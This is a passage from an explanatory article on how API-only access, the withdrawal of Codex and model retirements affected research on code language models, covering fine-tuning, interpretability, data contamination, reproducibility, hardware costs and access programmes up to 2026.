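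The API also returned probabilities for up to 100 of the most likely next tokens. *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained On Code* (2021) used these to turn English sentences into formal commands. At each step, the paper's software considered only tokens that could lead to a valid command, and used Codex's probabilities to choose among them.

Xu and colleagues measured Codex's perplexity through the API, but couldn't rule out that Codex had trained on their test files. They also wrote that the API made it impossible to adapt Codex to other tasks, study how it works inside, add a component that looks up relevant code, or distill it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

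Another drawback was that OpenAI could change a model at any time. Some researchers left its models out of their experiments for that reason.

### Fine-tuning CodeGen to design chips

Verilog is a language for describing computer chips, and GitHub has far less Verilog code than Python code. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) collected about 50,000 Verilog files, only 300 MB of text, and fine-tuned several models on them. They tested the models on 17 problems, ranging from a simple wire to circuits that recognise a sequence of signals.

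Before fine-tuning, the largest CodeGen model rarely wrote Verilog that compiled. Fine-tuning raised the share of its programs that compiled on the basic problems from 13 to 94 percent. Across all the problems, 41.9 percent of the fine-tuned model's programs worked, compared with 35.4 percent for code-davinci-002.

The comparison favoured CodeGen because nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune code-davinci-002 in the same way, but code-davinci-002 still did better on the basic and advanced problems when the descriptions were most detailed. The results are good evidence that a university group could adapt an open model to a neglected language and outperform the best commercial model, though 17 problems are too few to estimate the margin.

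Researchers can sometimes fine-tune a model without having its weights. Thakur and colleagues also fine-tuned Jurassic-1, a closed model from AI21, through a service the company offered. With such a service, the model's owner decides which settings are available and how long the fine-tuned model stays online.

### Looking inside the models

In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether models rely on the same words in a task description as people do. Two programmers marked the important words in all 1,138 HumanEval and MBPP problems, and a third checked their work. A typical description had about 30 words, and both programmers marked seven of them.

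The researchers then used three kinds of method to estimate which words mattered most to six models: InCoder, CodeGen, PolyCoder, CodeParrot, GPT-J and GPT-4. The first uses the network's attention scores, which relate each token to earlier ones. The second calculates how much a tiny change in each input token would alter the output. Both require access to the network's internal values, so they work for the five open models but not for GPT-4. The third deletes or replaces words and checks how the output changes, which works through an API but takes many queries.

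All six models relied on noticeably different words from those the programmers had marked. The researchers examined 211 incorrect programs from CodeGen and GPT-4 and could explain 27 percent of the errors by patterns in the words the model had relied on.

The third kind of method, the only one available for GPT-4, agreed best with the programmers' choices, and the 22 programmers in a user study often preferred its results. Lacking internal access was therefore less of a limitation for this question than one might expect. But Kou and colleagues could compare the methods only because they had the weights of the other five models.

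### Searching the training data

*Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) searched the GitHub part of the Pile and 60 GB of Python from The Stack to find out how many test solutions were in public corpora.

Their software moved through the files one character at a time and calculated how many single-character edits would turn each passage into the reference solution. It kept the 500 closest passages for each problem. A plagiarism detector then compared the structure of those passages with the solution's, ignoring variable names so that it could recognise copies with renamed variables.

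| Test | Solutions with a perfect match in the Pile | In The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

EleutherAI published the Pile six months before OpenAI published HumanEval, so the matches in the Pile must be ordinary code that happens to solve the same problems, not leaked test material. They still affect the scores. The largest CodeGen model, when trained only on the Pile, solved 14.6 percent of HumanEval but only 8.3 percent of the problems without a perfect match. About half of its 24 correct answers came from the 20 matched problems.

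Problems with common solutions are probably also easier, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers were able to test this on MBPP. StarCoderBase, which BigCode trained on The Stack, did better on problems whose solutions were in The Stack. Models trained on the Pile generally did worse on those same problems, so the problems weren't simply easier.

Riddell and colleagues used only the first version of CodeGen because Salesforce hadn't released the exact data for the later, stronger ones. Even developers with full access to their data can miss copies of test problems. *The Stack* reports that the BigCode team found HumanEval problems in its training sets only after training its models. The team later removed exact copies, but Riddell and colleagues still found matching solutions.

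### OpenAI withdraws the Codex API

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users by email that it would stop supporting the Codex API three days later. The email, which a user posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Who is still using Codex?*, described Codex as a free, limited beta and told all customers to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5-Turbo was not a simple replacement because, as users in the thread pointed out, it accepted about half as much text as the Codex model code-davinci-002, required a chat format and had no mode for inserting code into a file.

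Estimates of how many papers relied on Codex vary. The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and called this a likely undercount. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023) puts the number at 100 or more, with over 800 results on Google Scholar. Its search term was "openai-davinci-002", which is not the exact name of any Codex model and may have picked up papers on OpenAI's other davinci models. Some papers that mention Codex may have used it for only one comparison.

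Some researchers were partway through projects when the notice came. jkronand (2023), a Twitter user, had been preparing a tutorial on recent methods for solving school mathematics problems, and all of its code used code-davinci-002. *Multilingual Code Co-Evolution Using Large Language Models* (2023) had Codex results for one of its two sets of experiments and had to omit the model from the other. The laboratory study with students in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) was already under way, and switching models would have meant that some participants used a different system from the rest.

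AI Snake Oil explained that if a researcher gets a different result with a newer model, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

OpenAI's spokesman Logan Kilpatrick replied that Codex had been free and in beta, with strict usage limits, from the start. That was true, and it was a fair answer to companies that had built products on a beta, but a weaker one to researchers, who had no other version of the model to use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to keep Codex available for researchers, writing, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023).

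Researchers had to apply for access through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program. AI Snake Oil complained that OpenAI hadn't said who counted as a researcher or how many applicants it would accept, and had said only that access would last for "a limited period of time".

Access ended in stages:

- OpenAI closed the public API on 23 March 2023, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired models.
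- It was still running code-davinci-002 in June, when OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) recorded a 15-minute failure.
- In July, it set 4 January 2024 as the model's final shutdown date.
- Microsoft's cloud customers who already had the model running could keep it until 14 June 2024, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*.

*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) included Codex's outputs in its code release because its researchers doubted that free access would last. Others can still check the scoring of those outputs, although they can't generate new ones. After Codex was withdrawn, the language researcher Anna Rogers proposed that nobody should have to compare a new method with a model that isn't open and reasonably reproducible (reported in Willison, *3rd April 2023*, 2023).

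### Can anyone repeat the old results?

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat published experiments. They began with 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI models. Of those 69, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, but only five were usable. They ran most of these experiments 30 times, and partly reproduced two of the five studies and fully reproduced none.

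One of the five studies tested ways of adding information to a prompt to improve a model's summaries of code. Most of its experiments used code-davinci-002, so nobody could repeat them. Angermeir and colleagues reran a part that used GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they had to guess the exact version because the paper didn't name it. With the version they chose, the method still improved the summaries slightly for Java but made them worse for Python and PHP. In another study, GPT-4 had translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly into other languages. In the reruns, for which the researchers again had to guess the version, it translated about 46 to 55 percent correctly.

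Open weights would have solved only some of these problems. Of the 85 papers, 50 had missing or incomplete code or data. Among the 18 that looked complete, retired models were an obstacle for five, missing files for six, and unspecified software versions for six.

Angermeir and colleagues used gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 for the reruns, and OpenAI set a shutdown date for both of these too, 23 October 2026.

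Researchers still use closed models despite the limits of API access. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) reviewed 177 papers and found that 77 percent used open models and 60 percent used closed ones, with some using both. The number using only closed models was rising. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for science, with some exceptions, and that researchers should justify their choice of model in each study.

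### The cost of free weights

The weights of the largest CodeGen model took up 30 GB of graphics memory, according to Thakur and colleagues. The Nvidia RTX 3090, a top gaming card of the time, had 24 GB. Fine-tuning the model required about 250 GB because training stores several extra values for each parameter. A common method uses two bytes for the parameter, two for the direction in which to adjust it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. These 16 bytes for each of 16.1 billion parameters add up to 258 GB.

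| CodeGen version | Hardware for fine-tuning on Verilog | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion parameters | Two RTX 8000 GPUs | Two days |
| 6.1 billion | Four RTX 8000 GPUs | Four days |
| 16.1 billion | Three A100 GPUs | Six days |

A well-equipped university department had the hardware to use released weights, but many groups did not. OpenAI's API gave those groups free access to Codex, a stronger model than CodeGen. *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (2023) used a server with two RTX 3090s only to find suitable examples for its prompts, while Codex ran on OpenAI's machines. Querying Codex took about six hours per 1,000 test cases, so the paper limited its larger tests to 2,000 cases each.

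Paid APIs can also be cheap. Angermeir and colleagues spent 30 to 40 dollars on 30 repetitions of each of four studies, although a single run of the translation study cost about 30 dollars. The team whose study with students was interrupted by the Codex notice recommended open models for future work, but acknowledged that they require a lot of GPU capacity. A group without that hardware may not be able to run the study at all if it follows this advice.

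### Does controlled access prevent misuse?

Developers also defend APIs as safer. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* states that online interfaces make it "substantially easier" to prevent misuse and also help companies sell access. The safety claim is plausible, since an API's owner can cut off an abuser's access.

It is well documented that controlled access hindered research, at least for Codex. There is much less evidence on how much harm it prevented for the code models of 2021 and 2022. Judging by OpenAI's malware tests, there may have been little to prevent. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still lists the effect of different forms of access on misuse as an open research question.

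An owner can also control access without limiting it as much as OpenAI did. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what outside examiners need, including fine-tuning, older versions, internal values and information about training data, and notes that a company can offer some of this through an API, such as the model before its final training stages. A company can also give selected researchers more access than the public. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Meta did this in 2022 for OPT-175B, a general language model, through a programme open to people in universities, government and civil society. The drawback of selection is that the owner decides who may examine its product.

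### Access to closed models in 2026

Researchers now have more ways to get cheap or free access to closed models. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programmes for academics, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, a similar one at the AI company Anthropic, and the NAIRR Pilot, which allocates computing resources for research in the United States. Several provide credits or subscriptions, which make a model cheaper to use but don't give researchers any more information about it.

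Outsiders who test for dangerous abilities, such as help with building weapons, may get more access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give evaluators adequate resources. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides these resources into access to the model, information about it and enough time to test it. These arrangements don't cover a software engineering researcher who wants to study how a model writes code.

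OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised versions, including Codex ones. Preview models may get only two weeks. These periods are much longer than three days, but still short for research that takes years to complete and publish. The first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months.

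In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. From 6 January 2027, existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs, and the models they have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base models.
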